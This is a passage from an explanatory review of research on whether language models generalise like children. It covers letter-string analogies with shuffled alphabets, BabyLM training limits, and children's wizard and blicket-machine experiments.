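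Other abstract concepts may not have such a simple form. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka and colleagues (2025) looked for directions, which are patterns of internal activity that stay the same when a concept appears in a different kind of question. They found stable directions for concepts like "antonym", but not for "previous" and "next". Many letter-string puzzles depend on those two concepts, so the lack of stable directions might help explain why models find some of the puzzles hard. A model could still have a concept without a stable direction for it, because the network could encode the concept in a more complicated way.

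### Objective, data or architecture?

Yang and colleagues studied a model that was already trained, so they couldn't say what had produced the mechanism. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) investigated this by training networks from scratch on two patterns, ABA and ABB. They then replaced a network's internal marker for one role with the marker for the other, and counted how often its answer switched to match the other pattern. Frequent switching means the network uses the roles to choose its answer.

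Whether the answer switched depended on how varied the training data was. With 200 training examples, the answer almost never switched, and with 100,000 it always did. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, it switched 5% of the time in networks that had learned two patterns and 95% of the time in networks that had learned ten. These figures are from when each network first became accurate. Networks with small vocabularies started with a cruder statistical method, but with much longer training they also developed the symbol-like mechanism.

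Li and Webb also tested whether networks had learned the rule or only memorised each token's role. In some training sets, each token always played the same role, so a network could get the right answer just by memorising which tokens were As and which were Bs. The test then reversed the roles. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while those with much larger vocabularies passed, presumably because learning the rule had become easier than memorising every token.

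Architecture mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that might help it handle symbols, and the mechanism still appeared. It even appeared in a simple network with no attention heads, though that network needed about twice as many training steps.

Other results suggest that architecture matters for some tasks. When Vafa and colleagues had networks track a position on a short line, transformers did consistently worse than networks that keep a running summary of what they have read. Quanta Magazine describes a proof that a single-layer transformer cannot combine facts in certain ways if it is too small for the number of possible questions. But modern models have dozens of layers, and one of the researchers behind the proof says it is hard to extend to them.

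The evidence against the training objective is strongest for the reversal curse, where accuracy depended on whether training ever required the model to predict the name. Even there, Ma and colleagues achieved a large improvement by changing only the data. In the other cases, the objective seems to do harm mainly when the data are narrow. If every puzzle starts well scrambled, or every token keeps the same role, a shortcut lowers the loss just as much as the general rule does. More varied data make shortcuts less useful. These results suggest that learning from tokens makes brittleness likely in some conditions, but not unavoidable.

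### From small models to large ones

Results from small models may not hold for large ones. Bhatia's model was trained only on the 15 puzzle, while a leading model learns from a vast range of tasks and then goes through several further stages of training. If Li and Webb's finding holds at that scale, this variety of tasks should favour general mechanisms. But they warn that nobody knows how the process unfolds in large models that learn from mixed data and are then trained further. Their small networks also reproduced only the first of the three stages that Yang and colleagues found in Llama, and applied the rule by a different method.

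Zhao and colleagues also gave two larger models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, extra training on their letter tasks, and accuracy again fell as the test cases became less like the training data. But this was the same narrow training the small models received, and it may itself have taught the larger ones to follow a fixed routine. The experiment doesn't show how they would have handled the tasks with only an explanation and a few examples in the prompt.

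The 15-puzzle failure may be similar to the trouble GPT-4 had with rare cipher shifts in 2023. If both have the same cause, o1-preview's results on rare tasks a year later suggest that further training can largely overcome it.

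## How do children deal with new situations?

By the age of four, children can learn an abstract rule from two examples and apply it to an object that appeared in neither. If the task is presented a little differently, children of the same age ignore the rule and choose whatever looks familiar. A fair comparison with language models must account for both results.

### From appearances to relations

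The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1988 that children go through a "relational shift", in which they compare things by appearance before they compare them by relations. For example, one could say that a cloud is like a sponge because both are soft and fluffy, or because both hold water. Softness is an attribute, which describes a thing by itself, while holding water is a relation, which connects one thing with another.

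*Metaphor as Structure Mapping* (Gentner, 1990) describes a quiz-show test in which two dolls gave different answers to questions like the one about the cloud, and children gave a token to the doll with the better answer. Four- and five-year-olds chose the relational answer 61% of the time, and seven- and eight-year-olds 69%. Adults, who did the task on paper, chose it 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so even the youngest children slightly preferred relational answers.

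Gentner considered three explanations for the shift. Children may grow in general mental ability, learn what adults expect of a metaphor, or learn more about the things they are comparing. If knowledge is the cause, the shift should come earlier in familiar subjects, and there is some evidence that it does. Four-year-olds know a lot about bodies. When Gentner showed them a picture of a tree and asked where its knee would be, they could point to the right place even when the tree was upside down. Gentner (1995) concluded that children and adults compare things by the same basic process but differ in the knowledge they apply it to. The shift itself is disputed. Usha Goswami argued against it in 1996, and Rattermann and Gentner (1998) defended it in *More evidence for a relational shift in the development of analogy*.

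### Chicken and egg

Young children often complete analogies by association. A four-year-old asked to complete "horse belongs to stable like chicken belongs to …" may say "egg" instead of the intended "chicken coop" (Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues, 2025, *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*). Eye-tracking studies reviewed in the same paper show that children up to about eight tend to look at the third term first and sometimes ignore the opening pair. Limited working memory and weak impulse control seem to contribute, since children do better when the task makes them look at the opening pair first.

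Preschoolers also tend to pick an answer that repeats something they have just seen. In one experiment with pictures of animals, three- and four-year-olds had to choose between a card that showed the same relation as the example and a card that showed one of the example's animals. They chose the card with the familiar animal more than nine times in ten.

A hint can change this. *Transformations and transfer* (Goddu, Lombrozo and Gopnik, 2019) describes earlier studies in which an adult called two examples by the same made-up word, "jiggy", and asked the child why both were jiggies. Children then chose the matching relation 72% of the time, compared with only 27% when they heard the word but weren't invited to compare the examples.

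So the children could make the transfer but often didn't unprompted. Similarly, in 2023 GPT-4 needed worked examples to add well in base 9. Researchers who give a model no hints should compare it with children who also got none.

### Wizards and their wands

Goddu and colleagues suspected that preschoolers did badly because the usual task gave them no reason to care about the relation. Matching cards is an odd activity for small children, but they spend much of their time working out what causes what, so the researchers turned the task into a story about cause and effect for 168 three- and four-year-olds.

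In one experiment, children saw a wizard called Gwen turn an apple into a bigger apple, then a dog into a bigger dog. They had to predict what she would do next, choosing between a small die that grows and an apple that goes flat. The growing die shares only the relation (getting bigger) with the examples, while the flattened apple shares an object. Other children saw the same pictures without the wizard and had to say which choice "goes best" with the examples.

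| Version | With a wizard | Without a wizard |
|---|---|---|
| Printed cards | 66% relational choices | 19% |
| Animations | 73% | 33% |

The pictures were the same in both columns, so the difference came from the story. Children still picked the right change 71% of the time when both choices showed the same object, which meant they couldn't just be choosing a new object because they liked it. Another group saw a wizard enlarge things and then had to choose between shrinking and flattening. They chose shrinking 73% of the time, apparently because they inferred that this wizard's magic changed size.

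This is good evidence that children can abstract from two examples, but they hadn't mastered the task. A score of 73% is what we would expect if they knew the answer a little under half the time and otherwise guessed between the two options. Three-year-olds who saw the printed cards did no better than chance, even with the wizard. If adults found both versions easy, a fall from 66% to 19% when only the framing changes would count as severe brittleness by the definition used for models.

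### The blicket machine

In another well-known set of experiments, children have to figure out how an unfamiliar box works. It lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on top of it, but nobody can tell which blocks are blickets by looking at them.

Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, used this machine to teach a general rule:

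1. Some participants saw that a single blicket was enough to start the machine. Others saw that it took two blickets together.
2. Everyone then saw three new blocks, D, E and F. Block D did nothing alone, block E did nothing alone, and D and F together started the machine.
3. The experimenter asked which of the new blocks were blickets.

If one blicket is enough to activate the machine, D can't be a blicket, and F must have activated it. If the machine needs two, both D and F are blickets. The new evidence is the same in both cases, so a participant's answer about D shows which rule they carried over from the first set of blocks.

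Four-year-olds who had seen the two-blicket rule called D a blicket 66% of the time, compared with 19% of the time for those who had seen the one-blicket rule. For adults, the figures were 24% and about 7%. The adults learned something from the demonstration, but most still assumed that one cause was enough.

Lucas and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, under which a learner multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence. Suppose the demonstration favours the two-blicket rule by 10 to 1. An adult who starts at 50 to 1 against the rule still ends at 5 to 1 against it, while a child who starts at 5 to 1 against ends at 2 to 1 in favour. Adults have met many machines with a single switch, and that experience usually helps them but misleads them here. McCoy and colleagues found a similar bias towards common cases in GPT-4, so part of what looks like a weakness of language models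 may affect any learner with a lot of experience.

Younger children's advantage appears even earlier, in toddlers. *The early emergence and puzzling decline of relational reasoning* reports that toddlers can work out that a machine responds when two blocks are the same, or when they are different, and that older children find these relations harder to infer. Wente, MacDonald and colleagues (2017) tested 435 people, including low-income families in Peru and the United States, and found that children learned both specific and abstract causal rules across cultures and income groups.

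Four-year-olds miss some causal inferences. If block A starts a machine by itself, then seeing A and B start it together gives little reason to think B can start it too. *Cue Competition Effects and Young Children's Causal and Counterfactual Inferences* (McCormack, Butterfill and colleagues, 2009) found this kind of inference in five- and six-year-olds but not in four-year-olds.

### How much evidence does each learner get?

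Children learn all this from far less language than a model gets. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on an amount of language that is realistic for a child. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) gives the limits as 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. At 20,000 words a day, a child would need nearly 14 years to hear 100 million words.

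DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, by comparison, was trained on 45 trillion tokens. If a word takes 1.5 tokens on average, that is 30 trillion words, or 300,000 times the larger BabyLM limit. The ratio is rough, partly because the training data also included images.

It also leaves out most of what a child learns from. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) note in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* that infants spend at least six months moving, touching and dealing with people before they show much command of language. Adults make learning easier by looking at the same things as the child and responding to what the child does. Many researchers think that evolution has also given children useful expectations about objects, people and language.

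Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, all of this counts as priors and experience, so the word count alone exaggerates the child's efficiency by some unknown amount. Word count is still a reasonable measure for some skills, such as knowing that the past tense of "go" is "went", which a child can't learn by looking and touching.

### Models on a child's budget

BabyLM entries show what networks can learn from this much text, mainly about grammar. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), a system by Edman and Fraser won on language tasks in the 10-million-word track in 2025. It learns to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, and during training it adjusts which words it hides. Entrants may go through the text up to ten times and use as much computing power as they like, so the contest measures how much a model can learn from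 limited data.

Only part of the text is what a child would hear, and *BabyBabelLM* (2025) puts the developmentally plausible share of the original collections at 39%. It also cites a study in English, French and German in which training on speech addressed to children didn't consistently improve a model's grammar. Parents' simplified speech may help children in ways that don't apply to a network, such as by holding their attention. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announces the 2026 round, which extends the contest beyond English.

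*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) objects to treating such models as stand-ins for human learners. With so little data, a model's behaviour depends heavily on its built-in bias, meaning its architecture, starting weights and the procedure that adjusts them. A success would therefore be evidence about children only if there were separate reasons to think that children have a similar bias. But to test the claim that brittleness is inherent, a network only has to learn from the same evidence as a child, even if it doesn't resemble one. The bigger limitation is that tests of grammar provide little evidence about whether a model can infer an unfamiliar rule, as children did with the wizards.

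Other researchers train models on video filmed from a child's point of view. In the BabyView project, 31 children wore head cameras for a total of 868 hours, according to *Characterizing young children's everyday activities using video question-answering models*. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM Challenge*, invite researchers to train a model solely on about 863 hours of this video. Their baseline models scored close to chance on tasks that required connecting words with pictures. Models trained on photographs with written captions came close to CLIP, an established model trained to match pictures and text from the web.

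Captions describe what is in the picture, but a parent may be talking about lunch while the camera points at the floor. Children learn from such loosely connected sights and words, but these models mostly didn't. Lin and colleagues think closing the gap will probably take new training methods, not new data.

That may be right, but the models were also trained on much less than a child experiences. If a toddler is awake for 12 hours a day, 863 hours is about 72 days of experience, and these hours came in pieces from many different children. The models also had no way to change the view to see what someone was talking about, as a child can by turning their head. A near-chance score under these conditions is weak evidence about what a network could learn from several years of one child's life.

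Another project, *BabyVLM-V2* (2025), has had more success. It trained a model on recordings from an infant's point of view, which the researchers had arranged into short conversations and pairs of images or video with matching speech. They tested the model on tasks adapted from the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of tests for young children. Paper Notes' *BabyVLM-V2* reports that this small model beat GPT-4o (2024) on some mathematical tasks. The result shows that a network can learn something useful from infant recordings, though the researchers had done some of the matching that a child has to do alone.

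### Is text without action enough?

Alison Gopnik, who worked on both the wizard and the blicket studies, draws a different lesson from them. She distinguishes passing on what other people know from finding out what is true. On her view, a language model is a cultural technology, like writing or a library, that gives people access to what others have worked out. A child faced with a strange machine has no existing answer to repeat and must discover how it works. Gopnik still defended such a gap between children and AI in her July 2026 essay, *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*.

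In a 2022 essay, LeCun and Browning similarly argue that a system that learns only from words will understand the world only shallowly, because much of what people know, such as how to move through a room or handle a tool, is never put into words. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in The Yale Review that people are "active seekers of information, not passive predictors of next tokens". She argues that they intervene in the world out of curiosity, and that they care about what happens as a result.

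The claim that learners need more than text is separate from the claim that they need to act, and the blicket study supports the second less than one might expect. In the experiment described above, the experimenter put every block on the machine, and the children learned the general rule by watching. They needed evidence from an intervention, but they didn't have to intervene themselves. Text also contains many records of other people's experiments, though a reader gets only the details the writer chose to include.

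The argument also fits today's models less well than those of 2022. Many now learn from pictures. Reinforcement learning rewards them for results, and agents run programs, read the error messages and try again, which is a way of finding out what is true. Mitchell herself notes that AI systems have won gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad and helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. It is hard to describe all of that as passing on what others know. Still, a mathematical guess is often easy to check, so success in mathematics doesn't show that a model could work out how to use an unfamiliar kitchen machine, where each trial takes time and may break something.

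AI agents can also explore in ways that look partly human. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared adults, children aged 8 to 12 and AI agents in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. In both people and agents, the variety of situations they visited rose quickly and then levelled off, while their control over the game kept growing. This is evidence against simply calling children active and machines passive, although people and agents may have explored for different reasons.

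### Predicting states instead of words

In LeCun's alternative, a network still learns by prediction, but it first turns its input into a compact description and then predicts the description of the next moment. In a video of a car approaching a junction, it would try to predict where the car will be and ignore how each leaf on the trees will move. To act, the system predicts the results of several possible movements and chooses the one that brings it closest to its goal.

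Meta's V-JEPA 2, a model from June 2025, works this way. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories where it had not trained. The tasks were simple, but the model did transfer what it had learned to a new setting. A million hours is more than 200 years at 12 waking hours a day, so predicting abstract states has not yet produced a model that learns from as little experience as a child does.

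### Robots with a curiosity score

Tinker and colleagues at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology tested whether curiosity helps a learner to generalise. Herald Business reports that their study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. Their simulated robot had to carry out commands such as "push red pillar". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes make 180 possible commands. The robot practised 60 of them, and the researchers tested it on the other 120.

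The robot learned to choose movements that earned a high total score:

score = reward for obeying + curiosity + variety of movement.

The curiosity term measures how much a new sensation changes the robot's internal estimate of its situation. In a simplified case with two possibilities, a sensation that raises the robot's confidence in one of them from 50% to 90% earns about 0.37 points, and a sensation that changes nothing earns zero. Whenever the robot achieved a goal, even the wrong one, a simulated tutor told it what it had done.

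After 60,000 rounds of training, robots with the full curiosity score carried out 85.1% of the commands they hadn't practised, compared with 41% for robots without it. But the robots without it reached 80.8% after twice as much training. Curiosity made learning much faster, but it wasn't necessary for generalising.

The size of the vocabulary mattered even more. With four verbs, four colours and three shapes, success on unpractised commands fell to 29%, although the robots again practised a third of the combinations. Li and Webb's networks, which never acted on anything, also needed varied training data before they used a general rule.

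The robots' progress resembled children's in some ways. They mastered the practised commands first and generalised later. When the researchers swapped the meanings of two commands, nine out of ten robots got them right early on, then got worse as they applied the general rule too widely, and finally recovered. Children do the same when they start saying "goed" after correctly saying "went". However, the robots were far slower than children, and their vocabulary had only 17 terms.

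Every robot in the study moved around and received feedback, so the experiment can't show whether action is necessary. Testing that would take another group of learners, trained only on written accounts of what the robots did and then tested on the same 120 commands.

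## Can models carry an analogy into an unfamiliar alphabet?

If abc changes to abd, what does pqr change to? Most people say pqs, because the last letter moved one place along the alphabet. Douglas Hofstadter, who studies how people make analogies, introduced such letter-string puzzles in 1984. They require so little knowledge that children, adults and language models can all attempt the same items. Researchers can replace the alphabet and keep everything else the same, which makes the puzzles a convenient test of transfer.

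The puzzles have no single correct answer. Someone could answer pqd, reasoning that the last letter turned into a d. Researchers usually mark this literal answer wrong, because most people prefer pqs and the rule behind it is more abstract. So a score on these puzzles measures how often a solver gives the answer researchers expect people to give.

### From the ordinary alphabet to a shuffled one

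Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave letter strings and other analogy problems to GPT-3 and students at UCLA. The letter strings involved six kinds of change, such as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, removing a repeated letter or sorting letters into order. In harder versions, solvers had to apply a change to doubled letters or to words ("cold cool warm"). GPT-3 beat the average student on most types of letter string. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve new analogy problems without training on them.

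Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that the problems might not be new to GPT-3, since many web pages discuss letter-string puzzles. They wrote versions that were less likely to be in its training data, using this alphabet:

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

They also made the letters move two places instead of one. If "x y l k" changes to "x y l b", then "t n j r" should change to "t n j a", because b is two places after k in the new alphabet and a is two places after r.

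GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds of change, while 121 students did about as well as they did on the ordinary puzzles. The exceptions were removing a repeated letter and sorting, where the answer contains only letters already in the question, so GPT-3 didn't have to find a new one in the shuffled alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a larger test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and compared 263 people with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy stayed fairly constant across alphabets, while the models' fell, most of all with symbols. With all alphabets combined, people got 75% of these puzzles right and GPT-4 (June 2023 version) got 45%.

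The contrast shrank as the puzzles got harder. When the second string differed from the first in three further ways, such as running backwards or having doubled letters, people scored 26% and GPT-4 20%, and neither did much worse with a shuffled alphabet. People also had trouble with symbols once a puzzle included one further difference. The evidence that people cope better with a new alphabet therefore comes mainly from easy puzzles.

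### What the comprehension checks establish

Like Wu and colleagues, both teams checked that the models had understood the change. Hodel and West gave GPT-3 the shuffled alphabet but moved the letters only one place. GPT-3 kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on every kind of change except replacing a letter with the previous one. Hodel and West took this as a sign that it could process the new alphabet, but their standard is lenient, since a model could lose 70% of its accuracy and still pass.

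As a more direct check, Lewis and Mitchell showed the models a new alphabet and asked which letter came before or after a given letter. Accuracy was generally high, so the models understood the instruction and could usually look up a letter's neighbour. This doesn't show that they could do everything else a puzzle requires, such as working out how far apart two letters are.

Lewis and Mitchell also tested digit matrices, which Webb and colleagues had invented for their study. These are three-by-three grids of numbers with one number missing, as in this example:

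| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | ? |

Every row contains the same three numbers, so the answer is 5. In the original problems, the gap was always at the bottom right. When the researchers put it in a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. In a separate check, GPT-4 correctly located the gap in all nine grids. When the researchers replaced the digits with symbols instead, GPT-4's accuracy barely changed (79%).

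This is a clear case of brittleness unrelated to alphabets. One possible reason is that a model can fill a gap at the end by continuing the text, whereas a gap in the middle requires it to use the numbers that come after the gap.

### Does it count if the model writes code?

In reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argued in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the shuffled alphabet tests two abilities at once. A solver must see the analogy and also count places along an unfamiliar list. Language models are known to be bad at counting, so a low score could come from the counting alone.

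To separate the two, they tested a January 2024 version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. One puzzle used Hodel and West's alphabet and asked what "k w b f" becomes if "q a h v" becomes "q a h m". GPT-4 solved it like this:

1. It wrote code to find each letter's position, counting from 0. The letters q, a, h and v are at 12, 13, 14 and 15, and m is at 17.
2. It compared the two strings. The first three letters stayed the same, and the last one moved forward by 17 − 15 = 2 places.
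3. It applied the same change to the new string. The letter f is at position 6, and 6 + 2 = 8.
4. It looked up position 8 and found t, so the answer was "k w b t".

Using code, GPT-4 solved 70 of 120 problems, a score not significantly different from that of the 196 people in the study. The prompt contained no instruction to write code and no mention that positions mattered.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu's journal version (2025) added controls. GPT-4 without code scored 21.7%, and the version that could run code scored 22.5% when told not to, so the improvement came from the code rather than another difference between the two systems. Letting GPT-4 reason in words helped a little, but it still did worse than people and than it did with code. When asked how many places apart two letters were, for distances of up to two places in either direction, GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time.

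Lewis and Mitchell's check and the one behind that last figure test different things, on slightly different versions of GPT-4, so their results don't necessarily conflict. A model can often name the letter after k and still be unable to say how far k is from b. The puzzles require both skills, because the solver has to measure a change and then repeat it.

The errors fit the counting explanation too. In one set of ten problems, each four-letter string gained a fifth letter two places further on. GPT-4 solved only the one problem in which it used code to measure that distance. In the other nine, it assumed that the distance was one place and got the answer wrong.

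Many of its other mistakes followed a defensible rule. In one problem, "x k l y w" becomes "x y l k w". The intended rule is to sort the letters into the new alphabet's order, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. In the journal version, 38% of GPT-4's errors followed an alternative rule, close to the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell had found in people.

Contamination probably doesn't explain the success with code. Hodel and West's problems were online before this version of GPT-4 finished training, but it did about equally well with a second shuffled alphabet that Webb and colleagues made up.

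Whether a solution that uses code should count depends on what the test is for. Webb and colleagues point out that GPT-4 converted the letters into numbers without being told to. They consider this step human-like because turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one is a large part of how people reason by analogy, even though people don't need a program to count letters.

A critic could answer that the puzzle tests the conversion itself. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a review, attributes the models' failures with new alphabets partly to trouble with re-representation, or describing a problem in a new way that makes the analogy visible. On this view, the code does the re-representation that the network couldn't. Once every letter has a number, all that remains is to notice that 15 became 17 and add 2 to 6.

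But GPT-4 wrote the code, so the idea of treating the alphabet as a numbered list came from the network, and the program only carried it out. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could abstract the rule and that unreliable counting hid this ability when it worked without code. That ability doesn't make the network robust, because a person can usually solve the easier puzzles without such help. Unreliable counting also doesn't explain the results on the digit matrices, where the solver doesn't have to find positions in a list.

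### Children try the same puzzles

None of these studies included children. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, a study that a journal scheduled for its January 2026 issue, tested 42 children aged 7 to 9 at a Dutch school, 62 adults and four language models. Everyone solved five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, then the same five in the Greek alphabet (near transfer) and in an invented list of symbols (far transfer). The list was on view throughout. The symbol list began like this:

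`* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ {`

The third puzzle looked like this in each alphabet:

| Alphabet | Example | Question | Expected answer | Literal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | e f → e h | k l → ? | k n | k h |
| Greek | ε ζ → ε θ | ι κ → ? | ι μ | ι θ |
| Symbols | `@ %` → `@ ^` | `# ~` → ? | `# {` | `# ^` |

In each case the second character moves forward two places. In the symbol list, `^` is two places after `%`, so the solver has to find the symbol two places after `~`, which is `{`. The literal answer copies the last character of the example.

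These were the average scores:

| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols | Change from Latin to symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% | +1 point |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% | +5 points |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% | −37 points |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% | −22 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% | −52 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% | −46 points |

GPT-4o beat the children by 23 points in the Latin alphabet, scored slightly below them in Greek and trailed them by 19 points with symbols. This is brittleness, because the puzzles kept the same structure and people's scores did not fall when the alphabet changed. From the Latin scores alone, GPT-4o would seem better at analogies than an eight-year-old.

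The children got 85% of the answers right on the easiest puzzle but only 38% on the hardest, in which "c d" becomes "b d" and the solver has to change "m m n n" to "l l n n". GPT-4o scored about the same on the hardest puzzle (39%). Unlike the models, the children didn't do worse when the alphabet changed.

### The trouble is with order

To find out what the models couldn't do, Stevenson and colleagues first gave them a list and asked which character came one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did well with all three lists, yet its scores on the analogies still fell from one alphabet to the next. Llama did well with Latin and Greek letters but not with symbols. Trouble looking up neighbouring characters might therefore explain Llama's results, but it can't explain Claude's.

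Next, the researchers tested each rule by itself. In the Latin alphabet, the models could apply all of them. The models could also repeat a character in any alphabet, as in changing "h i" to "h i i". With symbols, they had trouble moving two places forward or moving backwards, and only some could reliably move one place forward.

Repeating a character doesn't require knowing the order of the characters, but the other rules do. Models therefore seem to struggle with treating an unfamiliar list as an alphabet, with a "next" and a "previous", rather than with handling unfamiliar characters. Stevenson and colleagues suggest that this may be connected to the lack of stable internal directions for those two concepts.

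The models also made different mistakes from people. Children and adults never gave the literal answer, but it made up 21% of all of Gemma's answers, 13% of GPT-4o's, 8% of Llama's and 5% of Claude's. Claude more often applied only one of two changes, for example moving a letter but forgetting to double it. Children's wrong answers tended to be further from the expected one. For example, three children answered the "m m n n" puzzle with just "m m".

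The literal answer is defensible, so marking it wrong may account for some of the models' drop. The percentages above combine all three alphabets, but even if all of Llama's literal answers came in the symbol puzzles, counting them as correct would raise its symbol score from 27% to about 51%, still 28 points below its Latin score. For GPT-4o, the same assumption could remove the drop entirely. It's unlikely that every literal answer came in one alphabet, but the size of GPT-4o's gap depends partly on which answers the researchers accept.

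### How far to trust the comparison

The study covers only a few rules, since it has five puzzles per alphabet. It ran each model more than 50 times, so each model's average on these puzzles is fairly precise. But the runs used the same five puzzles with the characters shifted along the list, so they can't show how the models would have done with other rules.

Several details of the procedure also differed between people and models:

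| Detail | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Greek letters | Saw the characters themselves | Received names such as "alpha" and "beta" |
| Worked example | Two practice puzzles without feedback (adults also got an example with feedback) | "If a changes to b, then j changes to k" |
| Room to think | Could think before answering | At most ten tokens of output |

The worked example could only have helped the models, so it doesn't explain their failures. Spelling out the Greek letters makes the comparison with Latin less controlled, because a name like "epsilon" is longer than a single letter.

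The limit of ten tokens matters most. It's enough for a short answer, but it leaves no room to number the symbols or count along the list. The children could look at the list and work through it in their heads for as long as they needed. Webb and colleagues had found that GPT-4 did somewhat better with a shuffled alphabet when it could reason in words, and much better when it could also run code. Stevenson and colleagues' results show how well the models answered at once, but not how well they could have done with room to work through the problem.

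The order of the symbols also affected the results. The invented list didn't follow the order of Unicode, the standard computers use to number characters. In a smaller follow-up, Stevenson and colleagues rearranged the symbols into Unicode order. Claude 3.5's score rose from 40% to 72%, matching its score in Greek, while GPT-4o's stayed at 60%. Across the four models, the average drop from Latin to symbols shrank from 43 points to 25.

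The models may have learned the usual order of these symbols from their training data, and the new order conflicted with it. Children don't know the usual order, so they have no such conflict, just as four-year-olds had fewer expectations than adults about how the blicket machine worked. If this conflict caused some of the models' trouble, entirely unfamiliar characters might have been a fairer test.

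The models also had access to their earlier questions and answers, as people could remember theirs. This usually helped, but Llama scored 20% with symbols when it had that history and 43% when it didn't. Without the history, it still scored higher in the Latin alphabet, at 67%, but the drop was much smaller.

The main result holds despite these problems. All four models lost accuracy with symbols under every variation, while people didn't. But the size of the loss varied widely with the model and the setup, which is a reason not to treat any single figure as a measure of how well language models transfer what they know.

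The University of Amsterdam drew a stronger conclusion when it announced the study. It called the four systems "today's leading AI models" and described the results as evidence of a fundamental difference between human and artificial reasoning. But all four models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model.

No published work appears to have rerun the study with reasoning models, so its main finding is untested on current systems. Even *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, a review from May 2026, relies on results from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when it discusses letter strings. A reasoning model could write out the alphabet with numbers and count along it, much as GPT-4 did with code. The gap is probably smaller now, given how well o1-preview handled rare versions of familiar tasks in 2024.

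The newest evidence on letter strings comes from *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), which tested small open versions of Gemma and Qwen on the ordinary alphabet. After two examples, both could usually replace the last letter of a string with the next one in the alphabet. Replacing the first letter with the previous one in the alphabet was harder. Gemma got that letter right only 23.6% of the time, although it always copied the last letter correctly. A small model can therefore have trouble going backwards even in a familiar alphabet.

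### From words to symbols

Most everyday analogies depend on what things are and how they relate, but letter strings have no meaning. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) designed puzzles that required solvers to carry the meaning of words over to arbitrary symbols. They tested 194 people, mostly undergraduates at Brown University, and several models. The best-performing models were GPT-4 (March 2023 version), Claude 3 Opus (2024) and Llama 3 405B (2024).

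In one puzzle, a horse becomes `* * * *`, an ant `! ! ! ! ! !` and a chicken `! !`. What does a human become? The answer is `* *`, because mammals get asterisks, other animals get exclamation marks and the number of symbols is the number of legs. Nobody tells the solver which facts about the animals matter, so it has to pick out these two from everything one could know about them.

Claude 3 did not differ significantly from people in any of the four versions of this task, but each version had only 14 to 16 people, so the study could have missed moderate differences. GPT-4 beat people when the symbols depended on two properties that didn't involve counting, such as a relative's sex and generation (about 70% against 40%). But it scored only 20% to 30% when it had to produce the right number of symbols. Musker and colleagues think this reflects poor counting more than poor analogies, which supports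 Webb and colleagues' explanation for the shuffled alphabets. The review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* cautions that the result comes from a single experimental setup.

In another set of puzzles, the symbols followed the relation between two pairs of words:

- square → C C C
- rectangle → c c c
- circle → C C
- oval → ?

The expected answer is "c c", since an oval is to a circle as a rectangle is to a square. The three best models did not do significantly worse than people on puzzles like this. When Musker and colleagues put the same lines in a different order, people did as well as before, but the models did much worse. Claude 3's odds of giving the expected answer were about one sixth of people's odds. For example, if people gave the expected answer 80% of the time, Claude 3 would give it about 40% of the time.

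The models also had trouble ignoring irrelevant words. When the words on the left were unrelated, such as "banana" and "fireplace", a solver could still complete the pattern from the letters on the right. People's accuracy fell by about 15 points compared with the original puzzles, Claude 3's by about 50 and GPT-4's by about 60, although both models could usually complete the same patterns without any words. People's accuracy also fell sharply when only the last word was unrelated to the others, and one irrelevant extra line lowered accuracy by about 25 points for people and models alike.

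These results are evidence against the claim that models can handle analogies only with familiar material, since Claude 3 could work out new codes from a few examples. But the relations depended on the meanings of words the models already knew, such as "horse" and "rectangle". In Stevenson and colleagues' puzzles, the relations depended on an order the models had just been given. This difference may explain why Claude 3 did so well with meaningless symbols in these tests while Claude 3.5 struggled with them in Stevenson and colleagues' puzzles.

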